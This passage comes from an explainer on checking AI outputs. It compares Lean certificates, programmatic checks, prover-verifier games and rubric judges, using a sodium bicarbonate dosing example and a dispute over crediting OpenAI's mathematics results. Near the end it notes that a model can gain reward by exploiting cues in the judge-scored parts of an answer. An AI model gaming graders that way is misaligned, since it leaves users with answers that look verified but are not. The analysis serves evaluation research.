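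Even complete formalisation leaves some questions about a result open. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model produced a Lean certificate for each. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Lean can't settle such questions, because the statement it checks doesn't cover whether the proof is new, important or fairly credited.

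### Fewer questions for stricter checks

The sodium bicarbonate example shows how much of an ordinary question each check can cover. Lean can prove that $40\times65\times0.3=780$. A program can compare the recommended dose with 150, once someone with medical knowledge has supplied that number. A prover-verifier game could train a model to set out the calculation so that a nurse can follow it, but the game also needs the right answer in advance. Only the rubric covers whether the answer explains the danger of giving too much, and a judge has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

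Developers can combine checks, using the strictest one available for each part of an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a project that used programs to check problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either method alone. With this approach, a model can gain reward by cue only on the parts that a judge scores, but those may be the parts that matter most to the user. In the bicarbonate question, for example, Lean can certify the number 780, but a patient who received that much in four hours would get more than five times the recommended dose.
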